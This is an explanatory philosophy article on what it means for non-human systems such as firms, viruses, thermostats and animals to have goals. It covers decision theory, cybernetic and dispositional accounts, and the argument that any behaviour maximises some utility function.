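# When does a non-human system have goals? Criteria for viruses, firms, states and simpler systems

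## What does it mean to say that a system has goals?

A system is goal-directed if it acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others. People are the standard case, but scientists describe many other things this way. Biologists write that a virus "wants" to spread, economists that a firm maximises profit, and political scientists that a state prefers one treaty to another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that founded game theory, opens with both the individual who seeks to maximise utility and the entrepreneur who seeks to maximise profit. Philosophers disagree about what a system must be like to have a goal, and so about whether such statements are literally true of viruses, firms and states or only convenient shorthand.

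Saying that a system has a goal can mean three different things. It may mean only that the system tends towards some end state, as a virus population tends to grow wherever there are hosts to infect. It may mean that it is useful to describe the system as pursuing that end state. For example, an analyst who assumes that an airline seeks profit may predict its fares well without knowing anything about its managers. Or it may mean that the system has preferences that cause its behaviour, as when a historian explains a state's rejection of a treaty by its preference for a different one.

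Rivers tend towards the sea, but saying that a river wants to get there doesn't help anyone predict its course. So a system can have a tendency even where talk of goals is useless. Talk of goals can also be useful where the system has no preferences. For example, the airline's fares might track profit only because its managers copy whichever rivals have stayed in business. The causal claim requires more than a tendency or a useful description. The state's preference must have existed before the vote, and it must be true that the vote might have been different if the preference had been.

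None of these claims is about consciousness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of a person who wants for months to propose to a partner, and who has that desire even when not thinking about it. If Freud was roughly right, some desires never become conscious without a therapist's help. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, have held instead that a mental state must be at least potentially conscious. Anyone who agrees, and who also counts every goal as a mental state, must conclude that a virus has no goals. Moral responsibility is also a separate matter. A dog that steals a sausage plainly has the goal of getting it, but few people would blame the dog as they would blame an adult thief. Similarly, a firm could have goals without being an appropriate target for blame.

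### The propositional model

Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, gives the most precise model of pursuing a goal. The model describes a system by how it believes the world is and how it wants the world to be. Both concern propositions, which are ways the world could be. Philosophers often treat a proposition as a set of possible worlds, so "it rains at noon" is the set of all worlds in which it rains at noon.

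A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident a system is that a proposition is true. A utility is a number that measures how much weight the system gives to the proposition being true. Credences and utilities differ in what philosophers call direction of fit, which is whether the attitude or the world has to change when the two do not match. A firm that expects demand to rise has to correct its forecast when it finds demand falling, but a firm that wants a larger market share has to change the market.

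*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, uses "utility" to cover everything that motivates an agent, from bodily cravings to moral principles, and not just pleasure, wealth or self-interest. The textbook also holds that credence doesn't require language, because many animals have an inner picture of their surroundings that a credence function models well, though some philosophers hold that only creatures with a language have genuine beliefs. It compares the two terms with Newton's "mass" and "force", which Newton never defined and which get their meaning from their role in his laws. Understanding the terms this way leaves open whether firms and viruses have credences and utilities.

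The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the model its most flexible form in 1965. His formula for how desirable a proposition is to an agent reads:

des(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × des(Sᵢ and A)

A is the proposition being evaluated, for instance "the firm enters the market". The Sᵢ are the ways things might turn out, chosen so that exactly one of them must hold. P(Sᵢ | A) is the agent's degree of belief in Sᵢ supposing A is true, and des(Sᵢ and A) is how desirable the agent finds Sᵢ and A holding together. Σᵢ means multiplying these two numbers for every Sᵢ and adding up the products. The total is an average of the desirability of A's possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. On this model, a rational agent makes true the most desirable proposition within its power.

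The vertical bar makes the probability of an outcome conditional on the act. If a firm's entry would provoke a rival to cut prices, the firm has to use its chance of success given that it enters. The older theory of the statistician Leonard Savage kept acts, states of the world and outcomes apart, and worked properly only if the states did not depend on the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the difficulty with a smoker who is deciding whether to quit. How long she will live matters to her decision but also depends on it, so Savage would have to describe her problem in some other terms. Jeffrey put everything, including acts, into a single set of propositions, and as the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* explains, he left it to each application to sort them into acts, states and consequences. One drawback is that the agent appears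 to assess its own options from the outside, as it might assess the weather. This is arguably a defect in a model of human deliberation, but it seems less of one for a system that observers only ever see from the outside.

### A firm at the edge of a market

Suppose a firm gives success in a new market the weight 10, failure the weight −3 and staying out the weight 0, and believes it has a 0.4 chance of success if it enters. Entry is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−3) = 2.2. This is more than staying out is worth, so the firm enters. Either of two changes would reverse the decision.

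| Chance of success | Weight of success | Weight of failure | Worth of entry | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | −3 | 2.2 | enter |
| 0.4 | 10 | −8 | −0.8 | stay out |
| 0.2 | 10 | −3 | −0.4 | stay out |

In the second row, the firm is as hopeful as before but minds failure far more, while in the third it minds failure no more than before but expects it. An outsider who sees only that the firm stayed out cannot tell which explains the refusal. If success is worth 10 and staying out is worth 0, a refusal shows only that the firm thinks the odds of success are no better than the badness of failure divided by 10. Infinitely many pairs of beliefs and weights meet that condition.

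More choices would narrow the range. Suppose both reluctant firms are offered a gamble with the same two results and an announced 0.3 chance of success. The firm that gives failure −3 values the gamble at 0.9 and accepts, while the firm that gives failure −8 values it at −2.6 and declines. Their choices now distinguish the two firms, but only if each adjusts its beliefs to the announced odds.

Many economists have hoped to avoid guessing about beliefs and desires by defining preference through choice, an idea called revealed preference. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the strict form, in which there is no difference between what an agent chooses and what it prefers. This appeals to anyone who studies firms or viruses, because behaviour is what they can observe.

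But it is hard to infer preferences from choices. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who picks an apple over a banana because they falsely believe the banana is made of wax. The choice does not show that they like apples better. An indifferent agent that picks at random also leaves the same record as one with a real preference. To measure preferences in full, an observer needs to know what the agent would choose in situations that most agents never face, and merely offering such a choice may change what the agent believes. Most philosophers therefore treat a preference as a judgement that explains choices. The market case gives them at least some support, because a firm's decision to stay out "reveals" a preference for staying out but does not show whether the firm dreads failure or merely expects it.

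### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows

We have not yet said where the weights come from. Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and other ordinalists argued that the lack of a basis for such numbers was a fatal weakness. Choices show that someone ranks tea above coffee and coffee above milk, but the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit that ranking no better than 100, 0 and −8. If only the order is real, averages of utilities are meaningless. This is a serious problem for the firm, because the outcomes have the same order in its first two rows (success, staying out, failure) but the decisions are opposite.

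The philosopher Frank Ramsey found a solution in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern later published a simpler version. It uses an agent's ranking of gambles as well as plain outcomes. We set failure at 0 and success at 1 by convention, then find the gamble between them that the firm ranks equal to staying out. For the firm that gave failure −3, that gamble has a 3/13 chance of success, or about 0.23. For the firm that gave failure −8, the chance is 8/18, or about 0.44. These chances are the values of staying out on the scale from 0 to 1, so the distances between outcomes now correspond to something the firms are disposed to do.

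This works only for an agent whose preferences satisfy the theorem's axioms. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, and its preferences must not run in a circle. If it ranks B between A and C, some mixture of A and C must be as good to it as B. If it likes B at least as much as A, it must still do so after the same chance of some third thing C is added to both. (There is also a technical assumption that only the final odds matter, not the number of stages in the lottery.) An agent's preferences meet these axioms if and only if utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) formalises this result.

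The axioms fix the utilities except for their scale and zero point, the two things that differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we double the firm's weights and add 1, success becomes 21, failure −5 and staying out 1. Entering with a 0.4 chance of success now has an expected utility of 5.4, which still beats 1, and no other decision changes either. An outcome's utility therefore has meaning only relative to the utilities of other outcomes. Without some further assumption, nobody can compare the utilities of two agents either, so a claim such as "The firm wants this market more than the state wants that treaty" has no meaning in the model.

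Real people break the axioms. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But the same people prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. Removing a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so the axiom about adding a third thing requires the order to stay the same. No utilities for these sums fit both choices. The model can therefore fail to fit someone's behaviour if the observer decides in advance what counts as an outcome. An observer who can redescribe the outcomes afterwards (for example, as "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for sure") can make the model fit, and one who can choose any utility function can fit any behaviour.

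The theorem does not show that the agent contains these numbers or computes with them. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) observe that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger but still acts to keep her safe. Because the theorem uses only preferences, it assigns him the same utilities as before the blow, although they no longer match his desires. One may reply that such a Holmes is impossible, because someone's beliefs and desires cannot change in this way while their preferences stay the same. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this is an extra assumption about psychology that needs its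 own evidence.

An agent can have beliefs and goals without having numbers inside it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* warns against thinking of credences as "little numbers written in the head", and the warning applies to utilities too. The numbers represent facts that are not themselves numerical, just as a room can be at 20 degrees without containing the numeral 20. Sometimes even the facts are not precise enough to represent with numbers. Lorini (2021), in *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, instead uses two rankings of possible worlds, one by how plausible they are to the agent and one by how desirable. A political scientist who cannot put a figure on a state's dislike of a treaty could still use a model like that.

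### Realism and instrumentalism

Realists about goals hold that "the firm dreads failure" states something true or false about the firm. Instrumentalists hold that it is only a useful way of describing the firm, much as a retailer may plan for an average customer with 1.8 children even though no such customer exists.

Decision theorists have the same dispute about human agents. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic reading, on which credences and utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent an agent's preferences. Philosophers typically hold the mentalistic reading and economists the behaviouristic one. Okasha argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing what agents do, but that a theory of what they ought to do needs the behaviouristic one. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and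 the interpretation of decision theory*, defends the economists' view of preferences even for those who want to explain choices in everyday psychological terms. So there is no settled account of human preference to apply to firms and viruses.

The behaviouristic reading differs from instrumentalism, though the two are often held together. A dispositionalist holds that to have a belief or a desire is to be disposed to behave in certain ways, and that whether a system has such a disposition is a matter of fact. On that view a firm could really have goals even if it contained nothing but routines. Other realists require more than dispositions. The dominant view among philosophers of action, which owes most to Donald Davidson, is that beliefs and desires cause the behaviour they explain, and some realists also require an inner representation, a state inside the system that specifies how things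 are to be. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent, has been read as both realist and instrumentalist. Meacham and Weisberg point out that anti-realists, instrumentalists included, must also answer to the evidence when they describe the things their theories postulate.

The two views differ most clearly when two descriptions fit every preference equally well, as happens in Jeffrey's theory. Even a complete ranking of propositions that meets all his conditions need not determine the agent's beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two sets of beliefs that disagree about which of two propositions is more probable can both fit the ranking. Two firms in the market case illustrate this. Both value success at 10 and staying out at 0. The original firm assigns success a probability of 0.4, values failure at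 −3, and is as likely to enter as not. The second firm is more confident but much more averse to failure. It assigns success a probability of 5/6, values failure at −22.5, and has a 0.59 chance of entering.

| Proposition | Worth to the original firm | Worth to the confident firm |
|---|---|---|
| success | 10 | 10 |
| success or staying out | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| entry | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| anything at all | 1.1 | 2.7 |
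| staying out | 0 | 0 |
| failure or staying out | −1.1 | −4.4 |
| failure | −3 | −22.5 |

The two firms rank every option in the same order, yet one thinks that entry will probably fail and the other thinks it will probably succeed. Offering them a gamble at announced odds would distinguish them only if they believed those odds, and we can't learn from the ranking whether they do.

An instrumentalist can use whichever column is more convenient and deny that there is any further question about which is right. A realist holds that at most one column is right, so something other than preferences has to determine which, if either. The philosopher James Joyce thinks this is how it should be, since nobody should expect reasonable conditions on preference to determine what an agent believes. A firm offers fairly clear candidates, such as its sales forecast and the board minutes, which may record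 what the directors were afraid of. It is much harder to say what the candidates would be in a virus.

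## Is flexible and persistent behaviour enough?

From the 1940s to the 1970s, several scientists and philosophers tried to define goal-directedness by a system's observable responses to obstacles. On their view, a system has a goal if it reaches the same end by different routes and gets back on course after a disturbance. This definition applies in the same way to a falcon, a kidney, a torpedo and a firm, without assuming that any of them has thoughts.

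### From torpedoes to kidneys

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state and an intended one.

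In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow ignored an object's inner structure and considered only how the object and its surroundings affect each other. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A target-seeking torpedo meets this criterion, but a clock does not. Although people build clocks for a purpose, a clock's hands are not moving towards any final condition.

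The torpedo steers by negative feedback, adjusting its course according to how far off target it is at each moment to reduce the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some point, even if a snake strikes too fast to use them during the strike itself. Feedback can still fail, because a machine that overcorrects swings further to each side until it misses. They compared such a machine to a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

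Later writers put less weight on feedback and more on the pattern of behaviour it produces. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) traces this change through Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. Sommerhoff's 1950 definition also depended on what a system would do in other circumstances, while Braithwaite relied in 1953 on patterns of actual behaviour. The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the view its best-known form in 1977. For Nagel, a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organised now, whatever its history. A system that came together by accident could therefore have a goal, and a weapon could have the goal of killing people its designer never meant to harm. Nagel rejected the idea that goals require intentions or something like them. He thought a tadpole's development into a frog was plainly goal-directed, even though nothing in its genes resembles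 a desire.

The two central conditions are plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if, within limits, it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. Neither definition mentions purposes, so the account of goals is not circular.

Nagel's example was the water content of blood, which in mammals stays at about 90 per cent. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* explains that the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. This regulation shows plasticity because the water content returns to 90 per cent whether it has risen after a long drink or fallen after heavy sweating. It also shows persistence because the kidneys remove water faster if the person keeps drinking. It has limits, since kidneys can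 fail.

A firm could meet both conditions too. Suppose it keeps its profit margin at 8 per cent by cutting costs when a rival lowers prices and changing suppliers when materials become more expensive. It is then plastic and persistent with respect to that margin, whatever its directors believe.

### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl also behaves flexibly and persistently. It comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the side it is released, and it rolls back if someone flicks it. The price of wheat in a textbook market also returns to its equilibrium after a temporary shock, though few people would say that the market wants that price. Nagel himself admitted that the two conditions cover nearly every process that restores an equilibrium. If all these processes had goals, the concept of a goal would be almost useless for telling systems apart.

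The 1943 classification excludes the marble at an earlier stage. Only active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, can be purposeful, and the marble gets its energy from whoever flicked it. But Rosenblueth and colleagues also classed a bird's soaring as passive, because the energy is in the air outside the bird, which implies that a gull gliding home to its nest has no goal.

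Nagel instead followed Sommerhoff in adding a third condition, orthogonality, which requires that the laws of physics alone would allow any size of disturbance to occur with any size of correction. The marble fails this condition. Its disturbance is its distance from the bottom of the bowl, and the correction is the force pulling it back. In a round bowl this force is W sin θ, where W is the marble's weight and θ is the angle through which it has moved, so at 30 degrees the force must be half the marble's weight. With the blood, by contrast, physics alone would allow the kidneys to remove a lot of water or hardly any after someone drinks a litre. The correction matches the disturbance because of the way the body is organised.

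The condition needs refining, because persistence means that the correction varies with the disturbance, as it does in a healthy person. Bedau points out that a strict demand for independence would exclude most of the systems Nagel wanted to include. In response to a critic, Andrew Woodfield, Nagel therefore discounted any balance that the system itself brings about. The test is then whether disturbance and correction would vary independently if someone dismantled the system. Nagel's example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its supply of steam. If we disconnect the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms.

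Bedau replies that someone can dismantle the marble's system too, by smashing the bowl. Nothing then returns the marble to where the bottom used to be. Even in an intact bowl, the restoring force depends on the bowl's size. For a marble 5 cm from the bottom, measured along the surface, the force is about 48 per cent of the marble's weight if the bowl has a radius of 10 cm, but only about 25 per cent if the radius is 20 cm. So the link between disturbance and correction depends on the structure of the system as well as on gravity, and this dependence on structure was supposed to be special to systems like kidneys and governors.

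Bedau also tries several other versions of the condition.

| Requirement | Why it fails, according to Bedau |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | It admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | It admits a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet |
| The restoring forces are coordinated | It excludes the blood system, because kidneys and muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other |
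| The causal link from disturbance to correction is not simple and direct | It admits an elaborate pendulum whose length depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge |

The last of these is the least convincing. The traffic complicates the pendulum's motion but doesn't correct anything. A defender of Nagel could require the indirect link itself to make the correction, with some part of the system registering the disturbance and triggering a response. That would exclude the bridge traffic while still including the kidneys. But a part that registers a disturbance carries information about it, so the account would no longer be about outward behaviour alone.

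Bedau thinks the marble has no goal because its rolling does no good to anyone or anything. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance using a marble-like organ that rolls inside a bowl-like one. This organ rolls just as the marble does, but its rolling contributes to a goal. That is a reason to treat the two cases differently, but anyone who accepts it has to say what counts as good for a creature. Nagel wanted a definition that avoided such questions.

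### Goals that are missing or never reached

In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) concludes that no version of the systems view has succeeded. The marble is one of his reasons. Another is the salmon, which returns from the sea to breed in the stream where it hatched. If the stream dries up while the salmon is away, the fish still sets out for it, and its goal seems to be the same as if the stream were still there. But plasticity means reaching an outcome by different routes, and this salmon won't reach its stream by any route. An account based on feedback alone does even worse, because a stream that no longer exists cannot send signals.

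One could point to other salmon that succeeded, or to successes in previous years. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called accounts of this kind "trial and success" theories, and objected that they ignore behaviour directed at goals that are never reached. An inventor, for example, may spend years on a machine that nobody has ever built or ever will build.

Okasha's third reason is that behaviour does not identify a single goal. In the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. Its crouching is consistent with the goal of catching a mouse, but also with the goal of catching a bird. Even when behaviour succeeds, its goal can still be unclear. The kidneys keep the blood at 90 per cent water, which also protects the body's cells and keeps the person alive, and they are plastic and persistent with respect to all three outcomes. The market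 case involved a similar difficulty, because the reluctant firm's refusal to enter fitted many pairs of beliefs and preferences. Okasha thinks it is better to look for something inside the system that determines the goal, as the biologist Ernst Mayr did when he appealed to genetic programs.

### Is there anything to define?

Nagel and his opponents assumed that they already knew which processes were goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases, and they tested their definitions against those judgements. This makes sense if goal-directed processes form a natural kind, a class whose members, like samples of gold, share something important whether or not anyone has noticed it. Okasha doubts that they do. The supposed class includes the growth of an embryo, the regulation of body temperature, migration, the writing of an article and the running of an engine. All of these reliably reach some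 end point despite disturbances, but a biologist who learns how a tadpole becomes a frog learns nothing from that about how a salamander regrows a limb or how a salmon finds its stream.

Human action fits the pattern of flexible and persistent behaviour especially badly. People often give up after one setback or start on something else, yet their actions are the standard example of pursuing a goal. Okasha suggests that theorists count human actions as goal-directed because they come from a mental representation of the goal, not because they look much like temperature regulation.

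Perhaps the members of the class are alike only in how they strike human observers. Okasha, citing a 2011 book by Barrett, notes that many studies have found that people tend from a young age to see intention and purpose where there is none. In the best-known demonstration, from 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a rectangle. Nearly all the viewers described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who chased, fought or hid from one another.

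Experts, too, may mistake a simple rule for a plan. Portia spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and they scan the ground beforehand as if planning a route. Experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about which way to move, based on whether there are horizontal lines in their field of vision, and do no planning.

If goals are projections of this kind, both test cases become easy. A salmon strikes us as trying to get somewhere, even after its stream has dried up, while a marble rarely does. But then "the salmon has a goal" is partly a statement about people. On a related view, a system's goals depend on human interest in it. Bedau objects that there must be undiscovered creatures with goals that nobody has ever cared about. A projectivist could answer that those creatures would strike us as having goals if we saw them.

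The psychological evidence does not settle whether a system has goals, because a bias towards seeing purpose does not rule out real purposes. But it does weaken Nagel's method, which relied on intuitive judgements about particular cases as data.

### Goals as dispositions

The obvious way to deal with a system's failure to reach its goal is to ask what it would do if circumstances were different. Scheffler's cat never catches a mouse, but it would have chased and caught one if one had appeared. Tugby thinks this approach is probably the best hope for reducing goals to behaviour, but that it faces problems philosophers have already met in trying to define dispositions such as fragility.

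The simple definition of fragility is that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The philosopher C. B. Martin showed that such definitions fail when the test itself removes the disposition. He described a live wire connected to a device that cuts off the power the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live, but no current would flow if someone tested it. Tugby constructs the same problem for the cat. Suppose its owner would offer it something tastier as soon as a mouse appeared, and the cat would then lose interest in the mouse. The cat would not catch a mouse if one appeared, even though it is crouching there to catch one.

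One could repair the definition by requiring the cat's inner state to stay the same throughout the test. But a system can also behave as if it had a goal that it lacks. A bird of prey that always misjudges its strike, wounding its victims without killing them, behaves just as it would if wounding were its goal. And the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it is not crouching there for cream. A definition could exclude all interference, but nobody can list every possible obstacle. If "obstacle" just means whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the definition only means that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

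Attempts to define fragility by how an object would behave if struck failed in similar ways, and many philosophers concluded that dispositions are real properties, often called powers, that can't be reduced to facts about what would happen. On this view, a glass would break if struck because it is fragile, not the other way round. Tugby suggests that having a goal could be a power of this sort, which a system can exercise from many starting points and despite many obstacles.

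This suits the salmon well. A salmon can have the power to reach its stream even if the stream has dried up, just as a glass that is always wrapped in foam is still fragile. Tugby admits that it is less clear how the theory would handle a goal that is impossible to achieve. Someone trying to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass, has a goal that no power could realise. The salmon's goal need not be impossible in this way, since the stream could have survived.

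The marble is a harder case, because it has a power to return to the bottom of the bowl. Tugby leaves open how plastic and persistent a power must be to count as a goal, and he accepts that with a low threshold most powers, or even all, might qualify. Since dispositions come in degrees, he could say that the marble is goal-directed to a very small degree. The theory also offers little help in discovering what a system's goal is. If the cat has a power directed at mice, then its goal is a mouse, but an observer still has only its crouching as evidence. Tugby can fairly reply that what makes something a goal is a separate question from how anyone finds out about it. Okasha makes the same point against Nagel.

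### Direction from outside

The biologist Daniel McShea, later joined by the philosopher Gunnar Babcock, has tried to explain plasticity and persistence instead of using them to define goal-directedness. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, argued that in all seemingly goal-directed systems, a smaller thing moves within a larger structure that directs it. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, give the example of a torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship. The sound fills the water around the torpedo, so it can guide the torpedo from any starting point, which explains plasticity, and can still guide it after a current has pushed it aside, which explains persistence. They call the larger structure a field, and their theory field theory.

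Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, support the theory with experiments on dung beetles. A beetle rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line, before other beetles can steal it. Beetles that researchers fitted with small shields to hide the night sky became disoriented, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept straight. A second case comes from the biologist Michael Levin's work on flatworms. If an experimenter cuts off a flatworm's head and tail and alters the electrical state of what remains, the worm can regrow with a head at each end. It does the same after later cuts, although its genes have not changed. Here the field that directs the regrowth is inside the animal, but it is larger than the cells it directs.

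Field theory would resolve Okasha's doubt about natural kinds if the shared arrangement is real. It also gives researchers a reason to look for a field whenever they see goal-directed behaviour. But the concept of a field is very broad. When caribou move away from mosquitoes, Babcock and McShea treat the whole mosquito population as a field that directs the herd. They also count advertising and human desires as fields. To the objection that this is too broad, they reply that the concept of a mechanism is at least as broad and researchers still use it.

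Babcock and McShea accept the marble as goal-directed, though only minimally, but they think it lacks agency. *Agency as Internal Control* defines agency as a system's control over its own parts. A rock falling down a well heads for the bottom but controls no part of itself, whereas a bacterium controls the flagellum that propels it. This explains why the marble seems so unlike an animal, but Nagel's problem now arises for the word "agency" instead of "goal-directed". The definition also gives a hurricane some agency, because its rotation directs the eye within it, and most people would not call that agency.

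Whether a salmon still has a goal after its stream dries up depends on what is guiding it. Babcock and McShea discuss sea turtles, which use the earth's magnetic field to find the beach where they hatched. If a salmon at sea steers the same way, it keeps its goal, because the magnetic field is still there. Nearer its stream, however, a salmon follows the stream's smell, and a dry stream gives off none. According to *Field goals*, a sunflower without the sun's rays would stop turning because it would have no direction. By the same reasoning, a salmon searching for a scent that isn't there has lost its goal, although most observers would say that it was still looking for its stream. Babcock and McShea could appeal to a field inside the salmon's brain, since they treat desires as fields that direct the parts of the brain controlling movement. They would then have to explain what makes that field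 a desire for this particular stream.

The turtles raise the same difficulty even when nothing has gone missing. Babcock and McShea hold that the magnetic field is a turtle's only source of information about the way to its beach. But two turtles that hatched on different beaches can swim through the same part of the field and head for different places. So whatever determines which beach each turtle is looking for must be in the turtle.

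## Does a thermostat have goals if any behaviour fits some goal?

Scheffler's example of the cat shows that the same behaviour can fit several goals. A more general problem is that every behaviour fits at least one. If an observer can choose any utility function, a stone maximises utility as well as a falcon does.

### Why everything maximises some utility function

Let a history be a complete record of what a system senses and does, and let π be a fixed rule that determines what the system does at each point, given its history so far. Now define a utility function u on histories:

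u(h) = 1 if every act in the history h is the one that π prescribes, and u(h) = 0 otherwise

A system that follows the rule π produces a history with utility 1 whatever happens around it, so its expected utility is 1 whatever it believes about its surroundings. No history has a utility above 1, so the system maximises expected utility. A rule with probability p of departing from π at some point has an expected utility of 1 − p.

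The proof works for any rule, even a stone's rule of "do nothing", which the stone follows perfectly. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses the AI researcher Rohin Shah's version of the argument, with the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. This creature maximises a function that equals 1 if it does what it actually does.

An even simpler utility function gives every history the value 0. Abel, Barreto and colleagues point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that this function also fits every system, because it makes all the system's options equally good. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour have known this since about 2000.

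Both functions satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the theorem does not exclude them. The proof that uses u depends on the freedom to count the system's own acts as part of the outcome. Suppose a controller can bring a room to either 18 or 20 degrees each hour, and chooses 20 in even-numbered hours and 18 in odd-numbered ones. If utility depends only on the temperature in that hour, the choice in even hours requires 20 to be at least as good as 18, and the choice in odd hours requires the reverse. The controller must then be indifferent, and its utilities do not explain why it alternates. But if outcomes are whole histories, an observer can assign utility 1 to the alternation. Redescribing the outcomes in Allais's example uses the same freedom on a smaller scale.

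The function u also doesn't help predict what the system will do. An observer can write u down only if they already know what the system would do in every situation, because u only restates π in different notation. So if having a goal means only maximising some utility function, everything has a goal, and we learn nothing about viruses by finding that a virus has one.

### The dispute over thermostats

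A thermostat is a better candidate for having goals than a stone, because what it does depends on the temperature. The computer scientist John McCarthy made the best-known case for it in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He described a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed three beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

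McCarthy considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought that ascribing beliefs to a single thermostat was legitimate but not very useful, because anyone can understand how it works without them. He admitted that he chose the example partly to provoke.

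They were more useful for the heating system in his house, which had several thermostats, because they gave him a list of possible faults to check. When it became too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; another controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but "couldn't", because a valve was stuck.

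McCarthy preferred the ascription with the fewest beliefs that still accounts for what a system does, which ascribes none to a stone that never changes. He did not use complexity as the test, since he found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, which is much more complicated than a thermostat.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, also applied the intentional stance to the thermostat, which turns off the boiler as soon as it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. He even applied it to lightning. An electrician had given him good advice for protecting a water pump by explaining that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path.

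Dennett did not count a lectern as having beliefs and desires, because attributing them to it tells us nothing new about what it will do. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. But we already knew that it would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit, just as we chose u to fit π. A thermostat is also easy to predict without mentioning beliefs, so anyone who excludes the lectern on these grounds has to show that the thermostat is different.

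Searle (1980) rejected this whole approach in *Minds, brains, and programs*. He argued that people say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature because tools are extensions of their users' purposes. He considered such talk metaphorical and held that an adding machine literally understands nothing. In reply to McCarthy, he asserted that the study of the mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. He said that he was not arguing for this point.

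Searle's explanation of the metaphor doesn't cover every case, because people also say that lightning wants things, and lightning is nobody's tool. Being a tool also doesn't rule out having goals. A guide dog serves its owner's purposes but also wants food. Searle may still be right about the thermostat, but our using it for our own ends doesn't show that he is.

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2023) draws the line elsewhere. In *Five elements of group agency*, he thinks it implausible to count a sunflower as an agent, although it reliably turns to face the sun. An agent has to keep pursuing its goal when circumstances vary by more than the angle of the sun. Pettit does count a simple robot whose only goal is to set objects upright on a table. The robot has to detect whether a bottle is on its side and then adjust its movements to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction. It can fail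 by misjudging an object's position in poor light or by knocking a glass off the edge.

Pettit does not discuss the thermostat in this context, but it resembles the sunflower more than the robot because it responds only to temperature and can only turn the heat on or off. He says an agent must cope with variations that are "more significant, intuitively" than the sunflower's, but does not say how much more.

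### The right behaviour from the wrong source

Some philosophers think even a system with very flexible behaviour might have no goals. Christopher Peacocke imagined a marionette that looks and behaves like a human being but moves only as a remote controller directs. If the controller is a person, it is natural to say that the person has all the goals. An observer who watched only the marionette would see nothing to suggest this.

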